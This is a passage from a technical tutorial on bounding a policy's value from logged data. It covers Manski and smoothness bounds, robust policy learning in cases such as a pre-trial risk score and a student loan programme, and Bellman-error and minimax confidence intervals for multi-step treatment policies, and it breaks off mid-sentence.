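In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out what remains if we assume only that outcomes have known limits. Suppose rewards lie between $\ell$ and $u$. Let $C$ be the part of the target policy's value that comes from decisions the log covers, and let $q$ be the share of its decisions that the log does not cover. Then

$$C + q\,\ell \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; C + q\,u$$

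The width is $q(u-\ell)$ and doesn't depend on the number of records. For "always dose 4", $C$ is 0 and $q$ is 1, so the range is [0, 1]. The earlier coverage interval of 0.25 to 0.75, for giving half the patients dose 2 and half dose 4, is also a Manski bound.

Manski originally asked about the average effect of a treatment when nobody knows why some people received it and others did not. Suppose half of a group took a treatment and 60% of them recovered, while 40% of the untreated half recovered. If everyone had taken the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.30 from the treated half plus anything from 0 to 0.50 from the other half, which gives [0.30, 0.80]. If nobody had taken it, the same reasoning gives [0.20, 0.70]. The effect of the treatment lies between −0.40 and 0.60. When outcomes are between 0 and 1, this range always has a width of 1, half that of the range without any records,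 which runs from −1 to 1. It also always includes zero, so we cannot tell from the records alone whether the treatment helps.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. Suppose the hospital has unlimited records, so it knows that the recovery rates at doses 1 and 2 are exactly 0.40 and 0.50.

| Assumption about the dose curve | Dose 4 | Half dose 2, half dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates lie between 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0.25, 0.75] |
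| The rate changes by at most 0.15 per unit of dose | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.35, 0.65] |
| The rate never decreases | [0.5, 1] | [0.50, 0.75] |
| Both of the above | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.50, 0.65] |
| The rate never decreases, and each extra unit adds no more than the last | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.50, 0.60] |
| The curve is a straight line | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The second row uses a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast the rate can change with the dose. Dose 4 is two units from dose 2, so its rate can differ from dose 2's rate of 0.50 by at most 0.30. Dose 1 is further from dose 4 and gives a weaker range of 0 to 0.85. In the third row, monotonicity rules out any rate below 0.50 but doesn't restrict higher rates. In the last column, the patients on dose 2 contribute 0.25 for certain. Under the Lipschitz assumption, the others contribute between 0.10 and 0.40, which gives [0.35, 0.65].

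These ranges are sharp, meaning that some curve in the identified set reaches each end. For example, a curve that falls by 0.15 per unit after dose 2 satisfies the limited-change assumption, matches the data and predicts 0.20 at dose 4. Any narrower range would need a further assumption.

With the real log of 2,000 patients, sampling noise widens the range under the limited-change assumption by about 0.03 at each end, to roughly [0.17, 0.83]. Missing coverage accounts for 0.60 of the total width of 0.66.

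A limit on how much the rate can change between doses cannot show that an untried dose beats the best dose in the log. The lower bound for the untried dose is the rate at some logged dose minus an allowance for distance, so it is always below the best logged rate. Monotonicity, the assumption that the rate never falls as the dose rises, can show that dose 4 is at least as good as dose 2, but it rules out the possibility that a high dose is poisonous.

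### Borrowing from similar patients

Smoothness is more useful when the log includes an action for some patients but not for others. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) assume that similar patients have similar expected outcomes under the same treatment. The analyst can then use the patients who received a treatment to bound the expected outcome for a patient who could never have received it.

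Their method starts by splitting the policy value into two parts. The covered part comes from situations in which the logging policy might have taken the target policy's action, and importance weighting estimates it. The uncovered part comes from all other situations. To bound it, the analyst fits a value function $\hat f$ to the covered records, then assumes that expected outcomes for two patients can differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between them. With a single treatment, the lower bound on the uncovered part is

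$$\frac1n\sum_{i\,\text{uncovered}} \pi(x_i)\,\max\Bigl\{\ell,\ \max_{j\,\text{covered}}\bigl[\hat f(x_j) - L\,d(x_i,x_j)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $\pi(x_i)$ is the probability that the target policy treats patient $i$. For each uncovered patient, the formula takes the highest of the lower limits that the covered patients imply. The upper bound uses $+L\,d$ and takes the lowest of the upper limits. With several treatments, the analyst repeats the calculation for each one and adds the results.

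Suppose a hospital has given a drug only to patients aged up to 60, and wants to know what would happen if it treated everyone. The younger patients make up 80% of the total and recover at an average rate of 0.70, but the rate at age 60 is only 0.60. Of the remaining patients, half are 65 and half are 70. If the recovery rate can change by at most 0.02 per year of age, it lies in [0.50, 0.70] at 65 and [0.40, 0.80] at 70. The average over the older patients is then in [0.45, 0.75], and the policy value is in

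$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times [0.45, 0.75] = [0.65, 0.71]$$

Without the smoothness assumption, the range would be [0.56, 0.76].

Such bounds can be found directly with a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. It has one unknown rate for each patient and a constraint for each pair of patients, so 10,000 patients produce about 50 million constraints. Khan and colleagues prove that the short formula gives the same answer, because uncovered patients add no information about each other. In the example, the bound for the 65-year-olds implies a rate of at least 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 for the 70-year-olds, but the rate for the 60-year-olds already implies this. In general, the distance between two patients is never shorter through a third patient than directly. The number of operations for the short formula therefore grows like $n^2$, compared with a worst case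 of $n^5$ for a general solver. The formula remains valid when outcomes also have known limits, but it can fail if the analyst also assumes monotonicity.

Smoothness bounds converge slowly when patients have many features, because they require estimates of the expected outcome at particular points, usually near the edge of the covered region, whereas Manski bounds require only averages. With $p$ features, the mean squared error of the estimated smoothness bound shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(p+2)}$, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Halving the typical error takes about 8 times as many records with one feature and about 1,000 times as many with eight.

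### Testing the bounds on yeast and news

Khan and colleagues first tested the method on a standard classification data set about yeast, with 1,299 examples in four classes and eight features between 0 and 1. An action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The target policy sampled its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities. The logging policy used the same probabilities but set those below 0.05 to zero, so it never made some of the guesses that the target policy could make. Because the true classes were known, they could calculate the target policy's true value. The table gives the share of 10,000 repetitions in which this value was inside the computed interval or within 0.01 of it.

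| Limit $L$ | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The failures at $L = 1$ and $L = 2$ occurred because, in large samples, the fitted function was steeper than the limit allowed. No function then satisfied all the constraints, so there was no interval to report. This failure is useful because it shows the analyst that the limit is too strict. In the last row, the outcome limits of 0 and 1 hold by construction, yet a quarter of the intervals missed at 1,000 records because they allow for missing coverage but not for sampling noise in the covered part.

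The second test used visits to the front page of Yahoo in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article uniformly at random from a pool. From one hour with 16,628 visits, Khan and colleagues kept the 10,086 that matched a more selective logging policy, which showed certain articles only to users who scored above 0.5 on a feature associated with clicking. The target policies lowered this threshold to between 0.25 and 0.40, so they would show those articles to some users who never saw them in the selective log. The full random data provided an independent estimate of each policy's click rate.

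The fitted model alone overestimated the click rates, and the error was larger for lower thresholds. The smoothness intervals were wider where this error was larger. At $L = 1$, they were 73.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for the threshold of 0.25, where 16.8% of visits lacked coverage, and 91.5% narrower for the threshold of 0.40, where 4.3% lacked coverage. At the larger values of $L$, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the random data. This is encouraging, though overlap is a weaker test than containing the true value.

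Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy must achieve and then finding the largest $L$ for which the lower bound still meets that requirement, rather than fixing $L$ in advance. For example, to conclude that the policy with threshold 0.30 has a click rate of at least 4.5%, the analyst must assume that $L$ is at most 0.5. The slopes of the fitted function in the covered region give a minimum for $L$, but the true function may be steeper elsewhere.

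The same calculation works for dose 4. Suppose the hospital would accept a recovery rate of 0.25 at this higher dose because it is much cheaper. The lower bound is $0.50 - 2L$, which reaches 0.25 only if $L$ is at most 0.125. The rate rises by 0.10 between doses 1 and 2, so $L$ must be between 0.10 and 0.125.

### A pre-trial risk score in Dane County

Many public bodies follow a fixed rule, so their logs have no coverage at all for the alternative decision in each situation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, asked whether such a log could still support a better rule. Their case was the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received at a person's first court appearance after arrest. The judge must choose between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail.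 The assessment includes a flag for the risk of new violent crime, and the court calculates it by adding points:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| The current charge is for a violent offence | 2 |
| The current charge is violent and the person is 20 or younger | 1 |
| Another charge was pending at the time | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

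The assessment flags anyone who scores four or more points. Someone who faces a violent charge and has an earlier violent conviction always scores at least four (2 + 1 + 1), so we cannot learn from any log what happens when a judge is told that such a person has no flag. Importance weighting is useless here, because every logging probability is 0 or 1.

The data were 1,891 cases from a field experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. The experiment could be used to estimate the effect of showing the assessment, but it did not vary the flag among people with the same points. The flag depended only on recorded facts, so hidden causes of the logged choices were not a concern.

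To fill the gap, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered several classes of outcome models. One class limits how quickly the outcome can change with the risk factors. Another is additive, which means that each factor contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Under an additive model, unflagged people with a violent charge show how much the charge contributes, and unflagged people with earlier violent convictions show how much the convictions contribute. The sum predicts the outcome if someone with both were not flagged. If the model also allows pairs of factors to interact, the data give only a range for that outcome, because no unflagged person has both factors.

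The next step is robust optimisation, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Write $V(\pi, f)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ if the true value function is $f$, and $\pi_0$ for the existing rule. The method chooses

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f}\ V(\pi, f)$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions consistent with the data and the model class. Wherever a new rule agrees with the old one, the log shows the outcome directly. The worst case only matters where they disagree.

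This choice cannot do worse than the existing rule if the true function $f^*$ is in the set and the existing rule is among the candidates. The proof takes one line:

$$V(\hat\pi, f^*) \;\ge\; \min_f V(\hat\pi, f) \;\ge\; \min_f V(\pi_0, f) \;=\; V(\pi_0, f^*)$$

The first step holds because $f^*$ is one of the functions over which the minimum is taken, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest minimum of all candidates. The last holds because the log determines the existing rule's value, so that value is the same for every function in the set. With a finite log, Ben-Michael and colleagues use a confidence band that covers the whole outcome function at once, which lets a policy-maker limit the probability of ending up with a rule worse than the existing one. This protection makes the intervals wide. In the yeast experiments, Khan and colleagues found intervals built this way to be 1.4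 to 1.6 times as wide as their own, although theirs leave out sampling noise.

Ben-Michael and colleagues derived new rules for the violence flag and the bail recommendation that are as easy to read as the old ones and could produce better overall outcomes at a lower cost. How far a new rule can safely depart from the old one depends on how harmful a violent crime is judged to be relative to a flag.

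As an invented example, suppose a flag carries a loss of 1 unit and a new violent crime a loss of $K$ units. A new violent crime is committed by 10% of people with four points, who all have the flag, compared with 8% of people with three points, who have no flag. If the unflagged rate can rise by at most 4 percentage points per point of score, then at most 12% of people with four points would commit a new violent crime without the flag. Removing their flag avoids a loss of 1 unit per person and adds an expected loss of at most $0.02K$, so the worst case favours removal when $K$ is below 50. If the three-point rate could be 9% because of sampling noise, this limit falls to about 33, and the method keeps the flag when $K$ is above it.

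Similarly, the bail recommendation comes from a grid of two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime. For people without a violence flag or a serious violent charge, the existing grid recommends a signature bond when both scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. The log therefore contains no signature-bond recommendation for anyone with a 5 or a 6 on either score. If no alternative grid has a worst-case value above the existing grid's value, the method returns the existing grid. This is most likely when the scores have few records, the model class is broad, or the policy-maker demands high confidence. Keeping the grid means only that the records and assumptions cannot establish a safe improvement, so a better grid may still exist.

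### Student loans and air strikes

Eligibility cutoffs have the same problem as the flag, since everyone on one side of a cutoff gets the same decision. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) studies a Colombian loan programme for low-income students. In 2010 the national student loan institute used a different exam-rank cutoff for each department (region), with ranks from 1 (best) to 1,000. The cutoffs ran from 559 to 828, so a student ranked 700 was eligible in some departments and not in others.

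Because of this variation, one department's outcomes can be used to fill in those missing from another. Suppose students ranked 600 are eligible in both department A and department B, and A's enrolment rate at that rank is 4 percentage points higher than B's. At rank 620, only A's students are eligible, and 78% of them enrol. If the gap between the departments stayed constant, 74% of B's students at rank 620 would enrol if they were eligible. Zhang and colleagues let the gap change with rank, up to a limit that they estimated separately for each pair of departments. The median limit was about 0.5 percentage points per rank position. With that limit, B's rate at rank 620 would be between 64% and 84%.

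The data covered 11,635 applicants in 23 departments, and 79.4% of the applicants enrolled in higher education. The policy with the best worst case made 289 more applicants eligible and had an estimated lower bound of 80.1% on the enrolment rate, or about 82 extra enrolments. When Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of eligible applicants from rising, the method moved 49 places between departments, for an estimated gain of at least 34 enrolments. When they multiplied all the limits by up to four, the guaranteed gain shrank and the cutoffs moved back towards the existing ones.

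These gains are small and come without confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the limits from the same data, while the formal guarantee applies only to limits that are correct and fixed in advance. In simulations where the existing cutoffs were the best possible, the method lost some value in small samples, but the loss approached zero as the samples grew.

A rule that is no worse on average can still harm some groups. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023) address this in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, using data from the Vietnam War. The US military used fixed decision tables to combine 20 scores for each region into a security rating from 1 to 5, and commanders used the ratings when they selected targets for air strikes. Jia and colleagues looked for tables that would have led to better military, economic and social outcomes in early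 1970.

They replaced the worst case with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution over possible outcome functions, updates it with the data, and picks the tables with the highest expected value. A constraint limits the average probability that a group of similar regions does worse than under the original tables. This method can combine flexible outcome models with complicated decision tables, which is difficult in worst-case optimisation. The resulting tables rated most regions as more secure and put less weight on military factors. But the original rule never gave similar regions different ratings, so the conclusions about alternative ratings depend heavily on the starting distribution. A Bayesian average can hide this dependence, which bounds would show as a wide range.

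### Does the assumption do all the work?

One objection to these methods is that the analyst chooses the answer. With unlimited records, the range at dose 4 under a limited-change assumption is $0.50 \pm 2L$, so its width depends only on $L$. The analyst cannot learn from records of doses 1 and 2 how fast the curve changes beyond dose 2, so one who wants a narrow range can pick a small $L$.

The objection is correct about the width, but it applies more strongly to a single estimate. The prediction of 0.70 assumes that the whole curve is a straight line, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on its slope. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. Reporting a range for each of several assumptions lets readers use the one based on the strongest assumption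 they believe.

The data also restrict which assumptions the analyst can make. A rise of 0.10 between doses 1 and 2 rules out any $L$ below 0.10, so the limited-change range at dose 4 cannot be narrower than [0.30, 0.70]. A fall in the recovery rate between the two doses would have ruled out monotonicity. An assumption that passes these checks may still be false beyond the logged doses.

The table of dose ranges also shows which assumption a decision depends on. A doctor cannot justify preferring dose 4 to dose 2 by assuming that the curve is smooth, whatever value of $L$ they choose. They need to assume that the extra drug does no net harm between doses 2 and 4. Pharmacologists may have evidence about this from other studies, but the hospital's 2,000 records contain none.

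## Intervals for the value of a policy over many steps

Most treatments involve more than one decision. A dose that leaves a patient weak makes the next dose less likely to work, so the value of a policy depends on the situations it leads to as well as its immediate rewards, and an interval for that value has to account for both.

### A two-week course of treatment

Suppose the hospital gives the drug once a week for two weeks. In problems with several steps, researchers usually call a situation a state and a move between states a transition. All patients start in the same state. A week after the first dose, each patient is either stable or weak. The only reward is 1, for recovery after the second dose.

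The target policy gives dose 2 in both weeks. After the first dose, half of the patients are stable and half are weak. After the second, 90% of the stable patients and 10% of the weak ones recover.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9. The value of the first dose is therefore

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.10) = 0.45$$

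This is also the policy value, because all patients start in the same state. The calculation works backwards from the second week to the first, and the general rule behind it is the Bellman equation:

$$f^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb E\bigl[\,r + \gamma f^\pi(s',\pi)\,\bigr]$$

Here $f^\pi$ is the true value function of policy $\pi$, $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. $f^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s'$. The equation assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

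Over many steps, each policy has its own value function, rather than sharing one as in the one-step problem, because the value of today's dose depends on what the policy will do next week. The analyst therefore has to build a separate confidence set for each policy.

### Importance weights over long horizons

Importance weighting still works in principle, but a patient's weight is now the product of the weekly ratios of target to logging probabilities. If the logging policy chose between doses 1 and 2 with equal probability in each of two weeks, and the target policy always chooses dose 2, a patient who got dose 2 both weeks has weight 2 × 2 = 4, and every other patient has weight 0.

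Over $H$ weeks the weight grows to $2^H$, and only about one patient in $2^H$ contributes to the estimate. Of 2,000 patients, about 500 contribute after two weeks, about two after ten weeks, and probably none after twenty. Jiang and Xie show that the error bound grows like $\sqrt{C^H/n}$, where $C$ is the largest one-step ratio and $n$ is the number of patients. The bound stays manageable only when the target policy is very close to the logging policy. If $C$ is 1.05, for example, $C^H$ is only about 2.7 after twenty steps.

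They also give an example where importance weighting fails although the data are plentiful. Suppose every patient returns to the same state each week, so that each weekly dose is a new trial of the same choice. Two thousand patients over twenty weeks provide 40,000 trials, about half of them with dose 2, which is plenty for evaluating "always dose 2". But importance weighting treats each patient's twenty-week sequence as a single case, and no patient received dose 2 every week, so it has no cases to use. Methods based on the Bellman equation can use all the trials because they work with single transitions: a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

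### Why squared error picks the wrong function

In the one-step problem, we measured fit by comparing each prediction with the recorded reward. Over many steps, we can compare $f(s,a)$ with the target $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$, since the two should match on average under the Bellman equation. However, this comparison is problematic because the target contains $f$ itself.

Suppose the log has 3,000 records of dose 2 from the first week and 1,000 from the second, because many patients missed their second appointment for reasons unrelated to their health. Half of the second-week patients were stable. We compare the true value function with one that is too low for stable patients. The errors below are expected values, so they contain no sampling noise.

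| | True function | Low function |
|---|---|---|
| Value of first dose | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Value of second dose, stable patients | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Value of second dose, weak patients | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error, first week | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| Mean squared error, second week | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| Mean squared error, whole log | 0.120 | 0.067 |

The low function has the smaller error, so an analyst who minimised squared error would report a policy value of 0.27 instead of 0.45, even with more data.

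The true function does badly in the first week because it gives stable and weak patients very different values. Its target is 0.81 for a patient who becomes stable and 0.09 for one who becomes weak, and no prediction made before the transition can match both. The low function's targets are 0.45 and 0.09, which are closer together and therefore easier to predict.

In general, the mean squared error is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target around its average. The Bellman error is the gap between $f(s,a)$ and the average target. In the one-step problem, the variance was the same for every function, so it cancelled in comparisons. Over many steps, it depends on $f$, so a function can lower its mean squared error by giving all possible next states similar values.

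To remove the variance term, Leemon Baird proposed in 1995 drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying the two gaps between prediction and target. Because the draws are independent, the product averages to the squared Bellman error. This works in a simulator, but the hospital cannot observe the same patient's first week twice. Researchers call this need for a second sample the double-sampling problem.

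### Subtracting the best achievable error

With a single next state per record, the analyst can estimate the variance term and subtract it. Jiang and Xie credit this correction to work by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos in 2008. Hold the targets of a candidate $f$ fixed and measure how well another function $g$ predicts them:

$$\hat L(g,f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(g(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma f(s_i',\pi)\bigr)^2$$

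For fixed $f$ this is an ordinary regression. The best possible $g$ predicts the average target for each state and action, so its remaining error is exactly the variance term. The estimated squared Bellman error is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(f) = \hat L(f,f) - \min_{g\in\mathcal F}\hat L(g,f)$$

The true function is already the best predictor of its own targets, so its corrected error is 0. The best predictor of the low function's targets gives 0.27 for the first dose, 0.90 for stable patients and 0.10 for weak ones. Its mean squared error is 0.047, so the low function's corrected error is 0.067 − 0.047 = 0.020, which is correctly higher than the true function's.

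The confidence set for policy $\pi$ contains every $f$ in the class with $\hat{\mathcal E}(f) \le \beta$. For a class of $N$ functions, the radius $\beta$ is on the order of $V_{\max}^2\ln(N/\delta)/n$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. This matches the radius from the one-step problem except for the factor $V_{\max}^2$.

The correction works fully only if the class contains the best predictor of each candidate's targets. This assumption, called Bellman completeness, requires that for every $f$ in the class, the class also contains the function that gives the expected reward plus the discounted value $f$ assigns to the next step.

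Suppose the class contains only the true function and the low function. The class is then not complete, because neither function is the best predictor of the low function's targets. Of the two, the low function predicts those targets better, with an error of 0.067 against 0.071 for the true function. Its corrected error is therefore 0, and it stays in the confidence set however many patients the hospital adds. Adding the best predictor to the class makes the class complete, and with enough data the confidence set then excludes both the low function and the added predictor.

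A larger class is more likely to contain the true value function, but each added function brings new targets, and the class may not contain their best predictors. One solution is to keep the class of candidates small and search for $g$ in a separate, larger class. Completeness also holds for linear classes when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the known features.

Fitted evaluation, a popular method, repeatedly computes targets from the current function and fits a new function to them. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that, without completeness, this can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. For example, suppose two states have candidate values $w$ and $2w$, both lead to the second state, and all rewards are zero, so the correct value is $w=0$. If the data cover the two states equally,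 each refit multiplies $w$ by $6\gamma/5$. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 1.08, so any nonzero initial estimate grows without limit.

In the same example, at $\gamma = 5/6$, each refit returns the function it started from, so every $w$ has a corrected error of zero and the confidence set never shrinks.

### From Bellman errors to an interval

Write $V(\pi,f)$ for the policy value that a candidate $f$ implies, which is the average of $f(s_0,\pi)$ over starting states $s_0$. The ends of the interval are the smallest and largest $V(\pi,f)$ over the confidence set. To see how far they can be from the true value $V(\pi)$, follow the target policy step by step and add up the discounted Bellman errors:

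$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr] = V(\pi,f) - V(\pi)$$

The last term of each step cancels the first term of the next. Only the value at the start and the total reward remain. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, with step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ so that the weights add up to 1. Then

$$V(\pi,f) - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\bigl[\text{Bellman error of } f\bigr]$$

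In the two-week example, the low function has no Bellman error in the first week. In the second week, its error is −0.40 for the stable half of the patients. The discounted sum is 0.9 × 0.5 × (−0.40) = −0.18, which equals 0.27 − 0.45.

The log controls Bellman errors where the logging policy went, but the formula needs them where the target policy goes. Let $C_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. With high probability, every function in the set has a mean squared Bellman error of at most $2\beta$ on the logged distribution, so under completeness

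$$|V(\pi,f) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2\beta\,C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the interval is at most twice as wide as this. In the example where patients always return to the same state, $C_\pi$ is 2 for any number of weeks, whereas the importance weight is $2^H$. Long horizons still cost something. Relative to the largest possible total reward, the guaranteed width is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a change in the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times as large.

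For linear classes, the ratio $C_\pi$ is often far too conservative. Jiang and Xie show that the analyst can replace it with $\bar\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector along the target policy's path and $\Sigma$ is the logged feature matrix. This quantity also set the width in the one-step problem.

Finding the lowest and highest value in the set requires no estimate of $C_\pi$, because the interval widens automatically when coverage is poor. Adding a margin based on the error bound to a single best estimate would require $C_\pi$, which depends on where the target policy would take the patients, and this is generally unknown. For linear classes, the search is a convex quadratic problem that standard software can solve. For neural networks, each candidate $f$ requires its own search for $g$, and this nested optimisation is hard to do reliably.

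### Validity and tightness

An interval is valid if it contains the true policy value, and tight if it is short. The two properties need different assumptions.

A valid interval requires only realizability and a large enough radius. The best predictor of $f^\pi$'s targets is $f^\pi$ itself, so the subtraction is correct for $f^\pi$ even if it is wrong for every other function. The set therefore contains $f^\pi$, and the interval contains its value. In the two-function class above, the interval is [0.27, 0.45] for any amount of data, which is valid but wider than necessary.

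A tight interval also requires completeness and coverage. Without completeness, inaccurate value functions can have a corrected error near zero. Functions can also have small errors on the logged data but large ones where the target policy goes if the data lacks coverage.

A short interval therefore does not prove accuracy. If the class contained only the low function, the interval would be the single point 0.27.

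### Pairing value functions with density ratios

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, found an interval that survives such a mistake if a second set of assumptions is right. They add a class of density ratios. The true density ratio $w^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the target policy visits a state-action pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the log. Unlike an importance weight, it is not a product over steps. For any value function $f$ and any ratio $w$, define

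$$L(w,f) = V(\pi,f) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\bigl[w(s,a)\,(r + \gamma f(s',\pi) - f(s,a))\bigr]$$

The first term is the policy value according to $f$, and the second corrects it with the weighted average gap between targets and predictions in the logged data. $L$ equals the true policy value if either $f$ is the true value function or $w$ is the true density ratio, even if the other is wrong. A correct $f$ makes the gaps average zero for every state and action, and a correct $w$ makes the second term exactly the correction from the previous formula. Nothing in $L$ is squared, so the double-sampling problem does not arise.

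In the two-week example, the low function starts at 0.27. Its second-week predictions are too low by 0.20 on average, because they are 0.40 too low for half of the patients. The correct weight for the second week is 0.9, since each patient makes one second-week visit with a discount of 0.9. The corrected value is 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.45, which is the true value even though the low function is wrong.

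If the analyst trusts the class of value functions, any $w$ gives a valid interval, from the smallest to the largest $L(w,f)$ over $f$. Choosing the best $w$ for each endpoint gives an upper bound of $\min_w\max_f L$ and a lower bound of $\max_w\min_f L$. If the analyst trusts the class of density ratios instead, $w$ and $f$ swap roles in these formulas. Jiang and Huang prove that for convex classes the two intervals have the same endpoints in reverse order, so the analyst can compute both numbers and take the smaller as the lower bound without knowing which class is right.

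In all four cases in the table, the true policy value is 0.45 and the correct second-week weight is 0.9. "Both" means the true function, the low function and all their mixtures.

| Value functions | Second-week weight | $\min_w\max_f L$ | $\max_w\min_f L$ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 | [0.37, 0.45] |
| Low only | 0.5 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 | [0.37, 0.47] |
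| Low only | 0 to 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | [0.27, 0.37] |

The interval is exact when both classes are right and valid when only one is. In the third row, the upper bound is below the lower bound. An analyst who trusts that one of the classes is right can infer that the class of value functions is wrong. In the fourth row, neither class is right and the interval misses the true value. The order of the bounds does not distinguish this case from the third.

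Poor coverage affects only the density ratios. If the target policy takes an action that never appears in the log, the true ratio doesn't exist, and the interval's validity depends entirely on the value functions.

Jiang and Huang tested the interval on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with neural networks for both classes. As they enlarged the value network, the two bounds changed places, as expected from their theory. The interval was also much shorter than one based on the error guarantee of an earlier method. But their theory mostly ignores sampling noise, and with small samples the interval often missed the true value. They then widened it by bootstrapping, which meant recomputing it on many random resamples of the log. The widened intervals contained the true value every time, and with larger samples they were only moderately longer than the originals.

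### Three ways to compute an interval

Density ratios also give a new confidence set, which contains each $f$ whose weighted average gap is small for every ratio in the class. This set doesn't require Bellman completeness. Jiang and Xie note that it is valid under realizability alone and becomes tight if the class includes the true density ratio.

The search over ratios becomes easy if the class is a ball of smooth functions defined by a kernel, which is a measure $k$ of similarity between two state-action pairs. Let $\delta_i = r_i + \gamma f(s_i',\pi) - f(s_i,a_i)$ be the gap in record $i$, and $x_i$ its state and action. The square of the largest weighted average gap then has a simple estimate:

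$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the gaps of two different records, whose transitions were independent, so a similar patient takes the place of a second sample from the same patient. Yihao Feng and others developed kernel Bellman intervals in 2020. Their method keeps the functions for which this kind of sum is small, and the interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value among them. The method uses the transition records and a kernel, and a poorly chosen kernel leaves bad functions in the set.

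*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) focuses on sampling noise instead. Its method needs transition records, a sample of starting states and a list of features for the value function, but no logging probabilities. It computes the policy's value under many slight reweightings of the records and reports the lowest and highest results. The permitted departure from equal weights is proportional to $1/n$, with a constant taken from a standard statistical table for the chosen confidence level.

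For a simple average, this method gives the usual confidence interval. If 500 of 1,000 patients recovered, the permitted reweightings give recovery rates from about 0.47 to 0.53. For a policy over many steps, each reweighting also changes the estimated density ratio. Dai and colleagues show how to find each bound with a single nested optimisation, whereas bootstrapping would repeat the whole estimation many times.

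The interval provably reaches the chosen confidence level as the log grows, if the records are independent and the features can represent the true value function. If the features cannot represent it, the estimated policy value can be off by up to twice the largest error of the best approximation. There is also a finite-sample guarantee, but it can be so conservative that the experiments used the large-sample version.

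Dai and colleagues' first experiment had two actions and one step. The target policy chose the better action 95% of the time and the logging policy 55% of the time. Across 200 data sets for each setting, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were especially narrow.

The next tests used two tasks with a discount of 0.99: FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid, and Taxi, which has 2,000 states. In FrozenLake, the logging policy was a good policy with 20% random noise, which lowered its value from 0.74 to 0.24. CoinDICE had more accurate coverage rates and narrower intervals than three methods based on importance weighting, and its advantage in accuracy was larger than in the one-step test.

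The results on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, are harder to interpret. The method used a neural network and only 25 runs of 100 steps, and its intervals contained the reference value less often than intended. The reference value was the median estimate of many networks trained on logged data, so the test could not detect errors that all the networks shared.

A third method extends the smoothness bounds for untried actions to many steps. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the value function changes by at most $\eta$ per unit of distance between state-action pairs, and that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state. The observed next state is then the only possible one, so there is no double-sampling problem.

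In the one-step problem, the analyst knew the approximate value at each logged point and extended it outwards. Now the value at a logged point depends on the value at the next state, which may lie between records. Tang and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. For the upper bound, with $q_j$ as the current bound at record $j$ and $d$ as distance, they are

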